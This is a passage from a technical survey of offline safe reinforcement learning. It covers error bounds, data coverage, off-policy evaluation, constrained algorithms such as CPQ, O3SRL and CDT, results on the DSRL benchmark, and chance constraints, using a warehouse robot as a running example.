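The average is over the states and actions that the new policy visits in the real environment. This is a form of the simulation lemma, which *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) proves for rewards, and the same proof works for costs. The factor 1/(1−γ) appears twice because a wrong transition can change all later costs, and there are effectively 1/(1−γ) steps at which such an error can occur.

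With γ = 0.99, c_max = 1 and an average error of 1%, the bound is 0.99/0.0001 × 0.01 = 99. The total cost can never exceed 100, so the guarantee is almost useless.

A simple case reaches this bound. Suppose the model is perfect except in the starting state. From there, the real system always moves to a state that costs 1 at every later step, but the model predicts a move to a state that costs nothing. The first step makes up 1−γ, or 1%, of the discounted visits, so the average error is 1%. The model nevertheless predicts a total discounted cost of zero when the true cost is 99.

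A stronger assumption helps somewhat. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) assumes that the error stays below a cap in every state and derives the smallest bound that holds in all such cases. For a cap of 1% and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 49.7. A system reaches this bound if it stays in a state that costs 1 per step while the model gives it a 1% chance at each step of moving permanently to a state with zero cost. The predicted cost is then about 50, while the true cost is 100.

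Most models don't fail in the worst possible way, but Dann and colleagues argue that optimising a policy inside a learned model will exploit the model's errors. The model can therefore be 99% accurate on average and still fail at the one transition that matters.

### Coverage along the new policy's path

An operator can check a model or critic against the recorded transitions, but the bound requires its average error on the new policy's visits. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the lemma with two terms, one for the model's error and one for the divergence between the new policy and the policy that collected the data. Another way to connect the two is the *concentrability coefficient*:

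K = the largest value of ρ_π(s,a)/ρ_D(s,a)

Let K be the largest value of ρ_π(s,a)/ρ_D(s,a), where ρ_π is the new policy's occupancy measure and ρ_D(s,a) is the share of state-action pair (s,a) in the data. If the average squared error is ε on the data, it is at most Kε on the pairs the new policy visits. K is infinite if the new policy visits a pair that is missing from the data.

In the warehouse, the aisle accounts for 1% of the recorded choices. K is therefore 100 for a policy that always uses the aisle, 50 for the half-and-half policy and 1.01 for one that always takes the detour. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) derives an error bound for a learned critic that grows with √(K/n), where n is the number of recorded transitions. With 10,000 records, 100 of them aisle trips, the bound for the aisle policy is about the same as it would be with 100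 records collected by running that policy.

Over many decisions, a new policy can reach states that are rare in the data even if each of its actions is common. Suppose that at each of ten steps the recorded drivers either accelerated or held their speed, with equal probability. A new policy that always accelerates reaches top speed after ten steps, but only about one in 1,024 recorded trajectories did. The data have to cover the states that the new policy's earlier actions lead to and the actions it takes in those states.

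Older theory often required the data to cover every policy. *A Tutorial* (2025) shows how demanding this is with the board game Go, where almost every position is reachable under some policy, so the amount of data needed grows with the number of positions. Covering one good policy is a weaker requirement. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a finite K for the optimal policy is enough to learn a near-optimal one, but if K is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the behaviour policy. The algorithm must still avoid the other policies, because its estimates for them may be badly wrong.

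Nobody can determine K from the data alone, either. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the coefficient for the optimal policy depends on that policy, which nobody knows. For a finished policy, the operator knows the action probabilities but not how often the policy will reach states that are rare in the data.

### Estimating a new policy's cost from old trajectories

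*Off-policy evaluation* means estimating how a policy would perform from data that another policy produced. *Importance sampling* does this by reweighting whole trajectories. It multiplies each recorded total cost by

w = [π(a₀|s₀)/π_D(a₀|s₀)] × [π(a₁|s₁)/π_D(a₁|s₁)] × …

and averages the results, where π_D is the behaviour policy. The estimate is correct on average if π_D sometimes takes every action that π might take, and if the operator knows its probabilities.

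The difficulty comes from multiplying probability ratios over many steps. Suppose drivers chose between two actions at random at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always takes the first. A recorded trajectory that matches the policy at every step gets a weight of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, and all others get zero. In a dataset of 10,000 trajectories, there is a 99% chance that none match, and the estimated cost is then zero however dangerous the policy is. The estimate is unbiased only because the remaining 1% of datasets can give enormous values. Jiang and Xie call this the curse of horizon and say that refined versions of importance sampling scale similarly.

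Importance sampling does not use the fact that different action sequences often pass through the same states. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) explains that the concentrability coefficient for state-action pairs is always smaller than the one for whole trajectories, sometimes exponentially so. Fitted Q evaluation, which benefits from this, computes bootstrapped targets for all recorded transitions, fits a new critic to them by regression and repeats the process with the new critic. It does not require the behaviour policy's probabilities.

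However, Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result that the procedure can diverge even with unlimited data, exact regression and a critic that can represent the right answer. This can happen in a system with only two states, where state 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and every cost is zero. The critic has a single weight θ and predicts θ in state 1 and 2θ in state 2, so θ = 0 is exactly right. If half the data come from each state, every round of regression multiplies θ by 1.2γ, which is 1.188 at γ = 0.99. If θ starts slightly negative, the predicted costs therefore keep falling. If the data matched the discounted visits of a policy starting in state 1, with 1% of records from state 1 and 99% from state 2, the multiplier would be 0.9925 and θ would shrink to zero.

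*Bellman completeness* is sufficient to rule this out. It requires the class of possible critics to contain the exact target for every critic in the class. A bigger network doesn't reliably help, because the class must also contain the targets of the critics it adds.

*Density-ratio correction* estimates ρ_π(s,a)/ρ_D(s,a) for each state-action pair, multiplies the recorded costs by it, averages them and divides by 1−γ. It finds the ratios by requiring the reweighted data to satisfy the balance condition for occupancy measures, under which the robot acts in each state as often as it starts or arrives there. This avoids the long product, but it can't correct for state-action pairs missing from the data, and finding the ratios often means solving a minimax problem. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) lists difficult optimisation,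 the need for rich function classes and strong coverage requirements among the drawbacks of such minimax methods.

One proposed correction is for critics that are informative but wrongly scaled. It groups states with similar predictions, compares each group's average prediction with its average bootstrapped target, and adjusts the scale. However, a dangerous state and a harmless one with the same prediction get the same adjustment, and poor coverage also limits the benefit.

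For the warehouse's single decision, all three estimators estimate the cost of the policy that always uses the aisle as the average cost of the 100 recorded aisle trips. Each recorded collision adds 0.5 to this average. The true average is 1, but 40% of datasets contain at most one collision, which makes the policy appear to meet a limit of 0.5. Confidence bounds are used because a point estimate gives no measure of that risk.

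### Data without accidents

If every recorded cost is zero, a critic that predicts zero everywhere fits the data perfectly, even if the data include states from which an accident is inevitable. Suppose an operator stops a test robot whenever it is about to hit a wall. The last recorded state is safe, but the robot would have crashed without the operator. Such a state lies outside the *feasible region*, the set of states from which at least one policy can avoid every future violation.

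*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (May 2026) introduces PROCO, which artificially generates the accidents missing from the recorded data. A language model receives a description of the task and its unsafe states and writes a cost function, with instructions to make it stricter than the description. If real unsafe transitions are available, the function is tested on up to 100 of them and must flag them all. It must also flag a reasonable share of the safe data. If the function fails, the language model gets the results and tries again.

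PROCO also trains several models of the environment on the safe data. Starting from recorded states, it simulates a few steps of the current policy with some random noise and keeps only the trajectories that reach a state flagged as unsafe. It uses these to learn which states lie outside the feasible region, taking the most dangerous prediction among its models. It estimates reward only from real data, because including simulated transitions lowered the reward.

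The experiments added PROCO to three existing offline methods on 17 simulated robot tasks. The training data contained no unsafe transitions, apart from 100 per task for checking the cost function. A task counted as safe if the normalised cost was at most 1.

| Method | Safe tasks: alone / with PROCO | Average normalised cost: alone / with PROCO | Average normalised reward: alone / with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|
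| FISOR | 0 / 15 | 10.70 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.14 |
| CAPS | 1 / 12 | 4.96 / 0.69 | 0.38 / 0.11 |
| LSPC | 2 / 8 | 6.99 / 1.44 | 0.38 / 0.19 |

Removing the unsafe examples did not make plain imitation safe on any of the tasks. PROCO greatly reduced violations but also lost most of the reward. The safety threshold, a normalised cost of 1, is also generous, because it allows 10 units of cost when the methods aimed for zero. Even the best combination averaged about six units per trajectory.

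PROCO's results depend on both of its learned components. Safety declined without the language model's check against real data, and also when DeepSeek R1 replaced o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Longer simulations made navigation less safe because the learned dynamics models were less accurate for navigation tasks. The strongest theoretical guarantee assumes that the true dynamics always lie among the learned models' predictions, which a fixed dataset cannot confirm for actions it doesn't contain.

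### When staying within the data is enough

There is also evidence that ordinary offline algorithms can be safe without a cost critic, from Li, Misra and colleagues' *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They trained about 16,000 policies, many of them on deliberately wrong rewards (zero everywhere, random, or the true reward with its sign reversed). On several datasets for a simulated one-legged hopping robot, the policies trained on wrong rewards still hopped well and fell later than the behaviour policy.

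Li and colleagues attribute this to *pessimism*, which means assuming low reward or high cost wherever data are scarce. A pessimistic algorithm in effect solves a CMDP in which going outside the data incurs a cost. The hopping data stop when the robot falls, so the algorithm assumes the worst outcome after a fall and favours behaviour that keeps the robot going. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct.

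The safety result requires a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm, a large enough dataset, data that cover only safe states, and some safe policy that can stay within the data indefinitely. Good performance with wrong rewards also requires that policies which stay within the data tend to do the task well. This last condition often failed when the data came from many different policies. It also failed for a running robot whose recorded trajectories all had the same length, where training with wrong rewards usually did no better than imitation.

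A policy that stays close to the data can still be unsafe if the data are unsafe. In *OASIS*, Yao, Cen and colleagues (2024) call a dataset "tempting" if the behaviour policy earned more reward than the best policy within the cost limit, which it can only do by exceeding that limit. They show that the costs of a learned policy and the best safe policy differ by at most 2c_max/(1−γ) times the sum of two mismatches, one between the recorded states and the best safe policy's states, and the other between the two policies' actions. At γ = 0.99 and c_max = 1, a 10% mismatch in states alone allows a cost difference of 20.

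Li and colleagues also tested safety directly by removing all transitions with non-zero cost from a benchmark and training two pessimistic algorithms on the rest. The algorithms generally incurred low costs and performed comparably to the best specialised safe method for each task, except on tasks where the robot had to move in a circle. Li and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

This seems to contradict the PROCO experiments, where methods trained on similarly filtered data failed on almost every task. A likely explanation is that the two algorithms Li and colleagues used propagate the penalty for leaving the data backward through the whole trajectory, while imitation only keeps the next action close to a recorded one. But the PROCO experiments also included a method with conservative value estimates, and it was safe on only three of the 17 tasks. Neither paper tested the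 other's algorithms, so the disagreement is unresolved.

The effect of filtering also depends on which records the operator deletes. If the operator deletes an unsafe state's own records but keeps the step that leads into it, a pessimistic algorithm will avoid that step. In the warehouse, however, the collision happens during the recorded step. Deleting the aisle trips that ended in collisions leaves only successful ones, so nothing in the remaining data leads a pessimistic robot to avoid the aisle.

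## Offline algorithms that keep expected cost under a limit

Offline methods usually keep a policy away from unreliable estimates by penalising it for differing from the behaviour policy. To add a safety limit, a designer could train a cost critic and require its predictions to stay below d. The policy must then keep its predicted cost below d while staying close to the data. Xu and colleagues pointed out that when the data mix safe and unsafe behaviour, there may be no policy that does both.

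### Two constraints that conflict

Suppose the warehouse's records come from both hurried and cautious drivers, who together used the aisle on 80% of trips. The limit on average cost is 0.5, so the new policy may use the aisle on at most half of its trips. If its action probabilities may differ from the recorded ones by at most 0.2, it must also use the aisle on at least 60% of trips, so no policy can meet both requirements.

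A fifth of the trips took the detour, so the robot has enough data to copy them safely. The second constraint causes the difficulty because it depends on how popular an action was among the drivers, whereas a reliable estimate only requires that they took it often enough. Allowing a difference of 0.3 would solve this example, but in a larger problem the same allowance could admit actions that never appear in the data.

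Deleting the unsafe trajectories also removes the conflict, but it usually lowers the reward because an unsafe trajectory may contain long stretches that were fast and harmless. A good policy could combine these stretches with parts of safer trajectories, which researchers call "stitching".

### Filtering out unsafe actions

Xu and colleagues' algorithm, Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), drops the distance constraint and treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe instead. It has three steps:

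1. Raise the predicted cost of unfamiliar actions. A separate network learns which actions the data contain in each state. CPQ draws actions from the current policy, flags those that do not fit the recorded pattern, and trains the cost critic to predict a cost of about 1.5d for them.
2. Block reward backups through unsafe actions. The target for the reward critic becomes r + γ × 1[Q_c(s′,a′) ≤ d] × Q_r(s′,a′), where Q_c and Q_r are the predicted future cost and reward. The bracket equals 1 if the next action's predicted cost is within the limit and 0 otherwise.
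3. Apply the same filter when improving the policy, which maximises the average of 1[Q_c(s,a) ≤ d] × Q_r(s,a).

No driver tried 2 metres per second at the blind corner, so the first step raises the predicted cost of that speed. The other two steps then give that speed no value, however much time it would save. The raised predictions also spread to familiar actions near the edge of the data, so CPQ uses the cost critic only as a filter. In preliminary tests, a Lagrangian method that used this distorted critic did not work well.

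Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three simulated robots with a limit on motor torque. Half of the two million transitions for each robot came from a safe policy and half from an unsafe one. CPQ earned more reward than the other methods while meeting the limit. One of the other methods used separate multipliers for the cost and distance constraints, and these multipliers rose alternately until the reward had little influence.

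CPQ has weaknesses even when its critics are accurate. Its filter checks each action separately, so at a limit of 0.5 it blocks the aisle, whose average cost is 1, on every trip. The robot then earns 6, while the half-and-half policy would earn 8. Valuing blocked actions at zero is pessimistic only if rewards are never negative, as Xu and colleagues assume. Otherwise a blocked action can score higher than a permitted one. Their proof that unfamiliar actions end up over the limit also requires the behaviour policy to take each of them occasionally, so it does not cover actions missing from the data.

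### Searching for the right price

*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) introduced an earlier primal-dual algorithm, usually called CBPL, that treats the problem as a game between the policy and the multiplier λ. It updates λ using a cost estimate from fitted Q evaluation instead of a measured cost. CBPL assumes that the behaviour policy explored widely. Xu and colleagues found that it diverged on all three of their robots, and they attribute the divergence to large errors on unfamiliar actions.

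Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, kept the game but removed the separate cost evaluation. Their algorithm, O3SRL, allows λ only a few fixed values. A bandit algorithm, which learns from experience which of several options to pick, chooses among them. O3SRL then replaces each recorded reward with

r − λ(c − (1−γ)d)

and trains an ordinary offline algorithm on the result for ten steps before choosing λ again. The term (1−γ)d spreads the limit over the trajectory, so the policy gains from steps that cost less than this share and loses from steps that cost more.

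O3SRL met the cost limit even with just two values of λ. The policy changes little in ten steps, so it probably responds to the average λ over many rounds. If the two values were 0 and 5, choosing 5 in 80% of rounds would give an average of 4, the correct λ for the warehouse.

Chemingui and colleagues proved that with K values and T rounds, the distance from the game's solution is at most proportional to

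(error of the offline algorithm) + √(K/T) + 1/K

The proof assumes that the offline algorithm returns a value estimate that is correct on average, which is doubtful for a critic trained on fixed data. The proof is also for the average of all the policies, but the tested version keeps only the last policy to save memory.

### Pessimism about the data

*COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) avoids evaluating unrecorded actions. It searches directly for the best ratios ρ_π(s,a)/ρ_D(s,a), with a penalty on extreme values, whereas density-ratio correction estimates these ratios for a given policy. The final policy imitates the recorded actions, with more weight on those with high ratios.

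Reweighted cost estimates can be too low by chance, so COptiDICE uses an upper estimate. It considers all weightings of the records that differ slightly from the original and uses the highest cost that any of them gives. If two of the warehouse's 100 aisle trips ended in collisions, giving those two more weight raises the estimated cost above 1. But if no trips ended in collisions, the estimate is zero under every weighting. The upper estimate also does not correct errors in the ratios the network has learned.

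*Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2024) applies pessimism to the critics. Many critics fit a finite dataset about equally well. The paper's algorithm, WSAC, compares the new policy with a reference policy, such as the behaviour policy. Among the critics that fit, it selects the reward critic least favourable to the new policy and the cost critic that gives it the highest cost, both relative to the reference. It then improves the policy under these two critics.

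WSAC has a finite-sample guarantee. With n transitions, the amount by which the new policy can fall short of the reference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. The data need to cover only the reference policy. The safety guarantee is also relative to the reference, so an operator whose drivers exceeded the limit needs a different reference that meets it, and data that cover that reference.

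### Asking a sequence model for a low cost

The *Constrained Decision Transformer* (2023), or CDT, trains a transformer to imitate recorded actions instead of learning critics. It labels each recorded step with the reward and the cost still to come on that trajectory, and the network learns to predict the action from these labels and the recent states and actions. In use, the operator enters a target reward and the cost limit, and the software subtracts the actual reward and cost from them after each step. Because the limit is an input, one network can serve many limits.

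The labels do not show whether a good outcome came from good decisions or luck. In the warehouse, only aisle trips earned a reward of 10, and about 98% of them had zero cost. If the operator asks for a reward of 10 at zero cost, the best match in the data is an aisle trip, so the robot uses the aisle every time and has an average cost of 1. This could not happen in a deterministic environment, where the same actions from the same state always have the same cost.

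*Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes another problem, a shortage of examples near the limit. If an operator enters a limit of 10, the network relies on what it learned from trajectories with a total cost close to 10, and there may be few of these. Trajectories with a cost of 2 or 6 also satisfy the limit, but they have different labels.

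Boundary-to-Region therefore deletes every trajectory over the limit and relabels the rest. For a limit of 10, it adds 8 to all the cost labels of a trajectory whose total cost was 2, and 4 to those of a trajectory whose total cost was 6, so that both start at 10. The network then learns from all the safe trajectories what to do when the limit is 10. The method met the limit on 35 of 38 benchmark tasks. However, it cannot use the good parts of unsafe trajectories, and its filter keeps the aisle trips that stayed under the limit only by luck.

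Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reintroduced critics in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their transformer, QPT, generates candidate actions from different target rewards and costs, then chooses the one with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost fits the target. On a simulated hopping robot, the full method had a normalised reward of 0.88 and a normalised cost of 0.45. Without both the critics and the extra training examples for impossible targets, the reward was 0.04 and the cost was 1.49.

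QPT trains two cost critics and uses the lower of their predictions in the training target. This seems risky because it makes cost underestimation worse, which is why Xu and colleagues avoided it.

### Removing actions the budget cannot cover

With random outcomes, an exact gauge of the remaining budget punishes bad luck that no later action can undo. Brahmanage and Kumar replace it with a budget based on expected costs. Their method, budget-conditioned reachability, first ignores reward and learns V(s), the lowest expected future cost attainable from state s, and Q(s,a), the lowest attainable after taking action a there. With a budget z, the policy may take only actions for which Q(s,a) ≤ z. The next budget is

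z′ = V(s′) + (z − Q(s,a))/γ

The first term covers the lowest expected cost from the new state, and the second carries over whatever was left.

Suppose a trajectory consists of two warehouse trips, cost is undiscounted, and the limit on average total cost is 1.5. The detour always has zero cost, so V is zero at both junctions. Taking the aisle on the first trip has an expected cost of 1, which is within the budget and leaves 0.5 for the second trip, whether or not the robot collides. Taking the aisle again would exceed the remaining 0.5, so the robot takes the detour, and the average total cost is 1.

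Brahmanage and Kumar proved that every policy restricted in this way meets the limit on expected cost if V and Q are exact. The restriction can be tighter than necessary. For a single trip with a limit of 0.5, the method blocks the aisle, as CPQ does, and misses the half-and-half policy. In a small grid world where the best policy was known, the restriction reduced reward only slightly.

The offline version learns V and Q with an algorithm that uses only recorded actions. It then gives each recorded transition a random budget large enough to permit its action, so training uses the whole dataset and produces one policy for all limits. As with any cost critic, though, the estimated cost of the aisle would be zero if its records contained no collisions.

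The method was also tested on about two years of recorded ship movements in the Singapore Strait. In test scenarios drawn from the most congested fifth, the captains' recorded routes came within 555 metres of another vessel 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the learned policy. The policy reached its destination in 88% of runs. The surrounding ships replayed their historical tracks and could not react, so the comparison is only a rough guide to what would happen at sea.

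### The DSRL benchmark

Most of these methods have results on a common benchmark, DSRL, which *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced. DSRL has 38 tasks and more than 75,000 recorded trajectories. Of these tasks, 21 come from Safety-Gymnasium, where simulated robots navigate around hazards or run under a speed limit. Another eight come from Bullet-Safety-Gym and have shorter trajectories, and the other nine are driving tasks.

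To produce the benchmark's data, Liu and colleagues trained online algorithms under many cost limits, then removed some similar trajectories to keep a wide spread of rewards and costs. The data therefore include plenty of unsafe behaviour, which makes learning from them easier in one respect than learning from a careful operator's records.

The benchmark scores a policy with total reward R and total cost C as

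normalised reward = (R − R_min)/(R_max − R_min) and normalised cost = C/d

where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest total rewards recorded for the task. Normalised reward can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A policy counts as safe if its average normalised cost is at most 1, and a higher reward is an advantage only among safe policies.

Liu and colleagues trained each algorithm with three cost limits and three random seeds, ran each policy for 20 trajectories, and averaged the results. The limits were 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 for Bullet. Averaging over limits can hide a failure. For example, normalised costs of 1.6, 0.6 and 0.5 average 0.9, which counts as safe even though the cost exceeded one limit by 60%.

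In this first comparison, plain imitation of the safe trajectories was the only method with an average normalised cost below 1 on both sets of tasks. Its reward was 0.34 on Safety-Gymnasium and 0.52 on Bullet. CDT scored higher rewards, 0.54 and 0.68, but its costs were just over the limit at 1.06 and 1.04. CPQ's costs varied widely, from near zero on several tasks to above 9 on two button-pressing tasks. Liu and colleagues attribute such swings to errors in the cost critic. Underestimating the cost removes the penalty, while overestimating it makes the policy overcautious.

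### Results under stricter limits

In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) compared their method, which aims for no violations, with several expected-cost methods. They lowered the cost limit to 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for Bullet. The table shows the existing methods' results as of early 2024, averaged over nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks and the eight Bullet tasks. BCQ-Lagrangian adds a multiplier to an offline algorithm that chooses among actions similar to the recorded ones. TREBI generates whole trajectories with a diffusion model and steers them towards low cost.

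| Method | Safety-Gymnasium: reward / normalised cost | Bullet: reward / normalised cost |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all data | 0.35 / 6.05 | 0.72 / 10.58 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0.38 / 11.38 | 0.71 / 10.63 |
| CPQ | 0.02 / 10.58 | 0.32 / 5.28 |
| COptiDICE | 0.29 / 5.94 | 0.55 / 7.64 |
| CDT | 0.50 / 4.31 | 0.63 / 2.09 |
| TREBI | 0.28 / 1.36 | 0.56 / 2.45 |

No method in the table met the limit on average. CDT met it on two of the nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks and two of the eight Bullet tasks. A single task can dominate these averages. CPQ's average reward of 0.02 includes −1.01 on one task and would be 0.15 without that task.

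The normalised costs are far higher than in Liu and colleagues' tests, but much of the difference comes from dividing by a smaller limit. For example, imitation of all the data, which ignores the limit, had a normalised cost on the Bullet tasks of 3.36 in the first comparison and 10.58 in the second. These correspond to similar total costs, about 58 and 53 per trajectory.

Later papers use still other cost limits. Hu and colleagues set a limit of 10 for every task, while *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) used limits of 20 and 25 and retrained CDT, CPQ and COptiDICE for those limits. Normalised costs from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same limits.

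Papers that use the same cost limit can still report different results. Chemingui and colleagues, like Zheng and colleagues, ran the eight Bullet tasks at a limit of 5. Their average normalised costs for CDT were almost the same, at 2.07 and 2.09, and COptiDICE was far over the limit in both papers. But for CPQ, Chemingui and colleagues reported an average of 0.83, while Zheng and colleagues reported 5.28. On one task, where a car drives in a circle, CPQ's cost was 0.00 in one paper and 4.48 in the other. Such large gaps suggest that CPQ is very sensitive to its settings or implementation. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found CPQ, COptiDICE and the Lagrangian methods unreliable.

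Newer methods do much better. The table gives average results for three of them.

| Method | Tasks | Cost limits | Reward | Normalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O3SRL (2025) | 8 Bullet | 5 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Budget-conditioned reachability (2026) | 8 Bullet | 10, 20, 40 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| QPT (2026) | 8 Bullet | 10 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Budget-conditioned reachability (2026) | 21 Safety-Gymnasium | 20, 40, 80 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
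| QPT (2026) | 21 Safety-Gymnasium | 10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

O3SRL kept its average normalised cost below 1 on all eight tasks, and the other two methods did so on all 38 benchmark tasks. O3SRL shows the clearest progress because its cost limit matches the one in the 2024 comparison. Its normalised cost was 0.16, compared with about 2.1 for CDT, and its reward was about 0.1 lower.

QPT has the highest rewards in the table, but for each task Hu and colleagues reported the configuration with the highest test reward among those that tested as safe. An operator with only recorded data cannot choose a configuration this way. Some of their baseline figures are also identical to Liu and colleagues' averages over cost limits of 20, 40 and 80, although the stated limit is 10. QPT's lead over those baselines is therefore uncertain.

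### Why a lower limit can raise the cost

Lowering the limit to make an expected-cost method's policy safer can have the opposite effect. Zheng and colleagues tried three limits in each of three environments and found that a lower limit sometimes increased the final cost.

Errors in estimated cost alone can make a stricter limit raise the actual cost, because the limit tends to rule out accurately estimated options before underestimated ones. Suppose a well-recorded route has a true cost of 8 and an accurate estimate. A rarely used route has a true cost of 20 but an estimated cost of 3, and it earns slightly less reward. With a limit of 10, the robot takes the well-recorded route. With a limit of 5, it switches to the rarely used one, and its actual cost rises from 8 to 20.

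Each type of algorithm can also fail differently. If no action passes CPQ's filter, all actions have a value of zero, so the values don't steer the policy toward safer ones. A multiplier keeps growing while the estimated cost is above the limit, until the policy is optimized almost entirely for low predicted cost. CDT may be given a combination of high reward and low cost that no recorded trajectory achieved, which makes its choice of action unreliable.

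This effect does not always occur. Chemingui and colleagues trained O3SRL with limits of 5, 20 and 40 on four tasks, and lower limits produced lower measured costs on all four.

### What an average says about one run

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* trains its policy to avoid unsafe states. It uses the same benchmark and notes that the score constrains only the average cost across trajectories. With a limit of 10, a policy passes if half of its trajectories have zero cost and the other half have a cost of 19. If we know only that the true average is 0.8 times the limit, up to 80% of trajectories could reach the limit, or up to 8% could reach ten times the limit.

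A method's average cost can be under the limit even when individual results are far over it. In published results on a button-pressing task, budget-conditioned reachability had an average normalised cost of 0.79, where 1 is the limit, with a standard deviation of 2.10. Because costs cannot be negative, a standard deviation that large means at least one result was more than five times the limit.

Averaging over training runs can also hide an unsafe policy. On a drone task that counts as safe, O3SRL's normalised cost averaged 0.68 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.18. The only non-negative costs that fit these figures are two of about zero and one of about 2, so one of the three policies had twice the permitted average cost. Averaging over tasks has a similar effect. *DexDICE* (2026), an imitation method, kept its average cost below the limit on all three groups of tasks but exceeded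 the limit on seven of the 38 individual tasks.

Rare accidents may not appear in the scores. At a limit of 0.5, a warehouse policy that always uses the aisle is unsafe, but it has a 67% chance of scoring zero in a test of 20 trips and a 30% chance in a test of 60.

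## Chance constraints: limiting how often the cost limit is exceeded

An operator who cares how often a trajectory goes over the limit, and not only about the average, can replace the expected-cost limit with a *chance constraint*:

P(total cost > d) ≤ α

A tolerance α of 0.02 means that, in the long run, at most 2% of trajectories may exceed the cost limit d. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced chance constraints in 1959 for planning problems with uncertain quantities.

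An *individual* chance constraint gives each requirement its own tolerance. A *joint* chance constraint, which Miller and Wagner studied in 1965, sets one tolerance for the event that any requirement fails. In reinforcement learning, the requirements are usually that the system be in a safe state at step 1, at step 2 and so on. Wachi and colleagues write the joint constraint as

P(s₀ is unsafe, or s₁ is unsafe, or … or s_H is unsafe) ≤ α

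Suppose the probability of being in an unsafe state is 0.1% at each of 100 steps. The constraint on each individual step then holds with a tolerance of 0.1%, but if the steps are independent, 9.5% of trajectories enter an unsafe state. The joint constraint is a special case of the constraint on total cost, with a cost of 1 per unsafe step and d = 0.

Neither form accounts for how far a trajectory exceeds the limit, so once the limit is exceeded, further cost does not affect whether the constraint is met. A policy that tracks its remaining budget then has no incentive to limit cost for the rest of the run.

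### Why visit counts are not enough

A CMDP can be solved as a linear program because expected cost depends only on how often each state-action pair occurs. The probability of exceeding the cost limit also depends on which of these occurrences fall in the same trajectory.

Suppose a trajectory consists of two warehouse trips, the aisle now costs exactly 1 per trip, the detour costs nothing, and d = 1. Here are three policies:

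- Toss a coin once and take the same route on both trips. Half of the trajectories cost 2.
- Toss a new coin before each trip. A quarter of the trajectories cost 2.
- Toss a coin for the first trip and take the other route on the second. Every trajectory costs 1.

All three use the aisle on half of the first trips and half of the second trips. They therefore have the same occupancy measure and the same expected cost, but their probabilities of exceeding the limit are 50%, 25% and 0%.

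The example also shows why the set of permitted policies is generally not convex. If the robot takes the aisle with probability p₁ on the first trip and, independently, p₂ on the second, it exceeds the limit with probability p₁p₂. The policies "aisle first, then detour" and "detour first, then aisle" therefore never exceed the limit, but the policy halfway between them, with p₁ = p₂ = 0.5, exceeds it 25% of the time. At α = 0.1, an algorithm that moves gradually in a straight line from one of these permitted policies to the other passes through forbidden ones.

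Adding the remaining budget to the state, as Sauté RL does, turns the violation probability into an ordinary expected cost, with a cost of 1 when the budget first goes negative. A linear program can again find the best randomised policy, but it needs the transition probabilities and a separate copy of every state for each budget level and step.

### Stricter conditions that are easier to check

Many methods replace the chance constraint with a condition that implies it. The simplest comes from *Markov's inequality*. Because cost is never negative, the probability that it exceeds d is at most the expected cost divided by d, so the chance constraint holds whenever

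expected cost ≤ αd

The bound from Markov's inequality is close to exact if trajectories cost either nothing or slightly more than d. It is very loose if the cost varies little between trajectories. For example, an electric car that uses 80% of its battery on every trip never runs out, but the bound on its probability of running out is 80%.

The usual tool for the joint constraint is the *union bound*, also called Boole's inequality. The probability that at least one step is unsafe is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual steps, which equals the expected number of unsafe steps. Wachi and colleagues use this to show that an expected-cost constraint, with a cost of 1 per unsafe step and a limit of α, implies the joint constraint. The bound is too high by a factor equal to the average number of unsafe steps in trajectories that have any. If a robot that enters a hazard typically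 stays there for 20 steps, the bound is 20 times the true probability. A designer can close the gap by assigning a cost only to the first unsafe step, which requires one extra bit in the state to record whether an unsafe step has occurred.

*Value at risk*, or VaR, is the lowest level that the total cost exceeds with probability at most α. The chance constraint is therefore the same as VaR ≤ d. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst share α of trajectories, and can be written as

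CVaR = the minimum over η of η + E[max(total cost − η, 0)]/α

CVaR is never lower than VaR, so CVaR ≤ d implies the chance constraint. Unlike VaR, CVaR also rises when the worst trajectories get worse, so it can exceed VaR by any amount. An expected-cost constraint controls CVaR only weakly. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) shows that if the expected cost is at most d, CVaR can still be as high as d/α, which is ten times the limit at α = 0.1.

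*Cantelli's inequality* uses the average and standard deviation of the total cost. For any t > 0,

P(total cost − average ≥ t) ≤ σ²/(σ² + t²)

where σ is the standard deviation. Setting t = d − average and requiring the right side to be at most α gives

average + √((1−α)/α) × σ ≤ d

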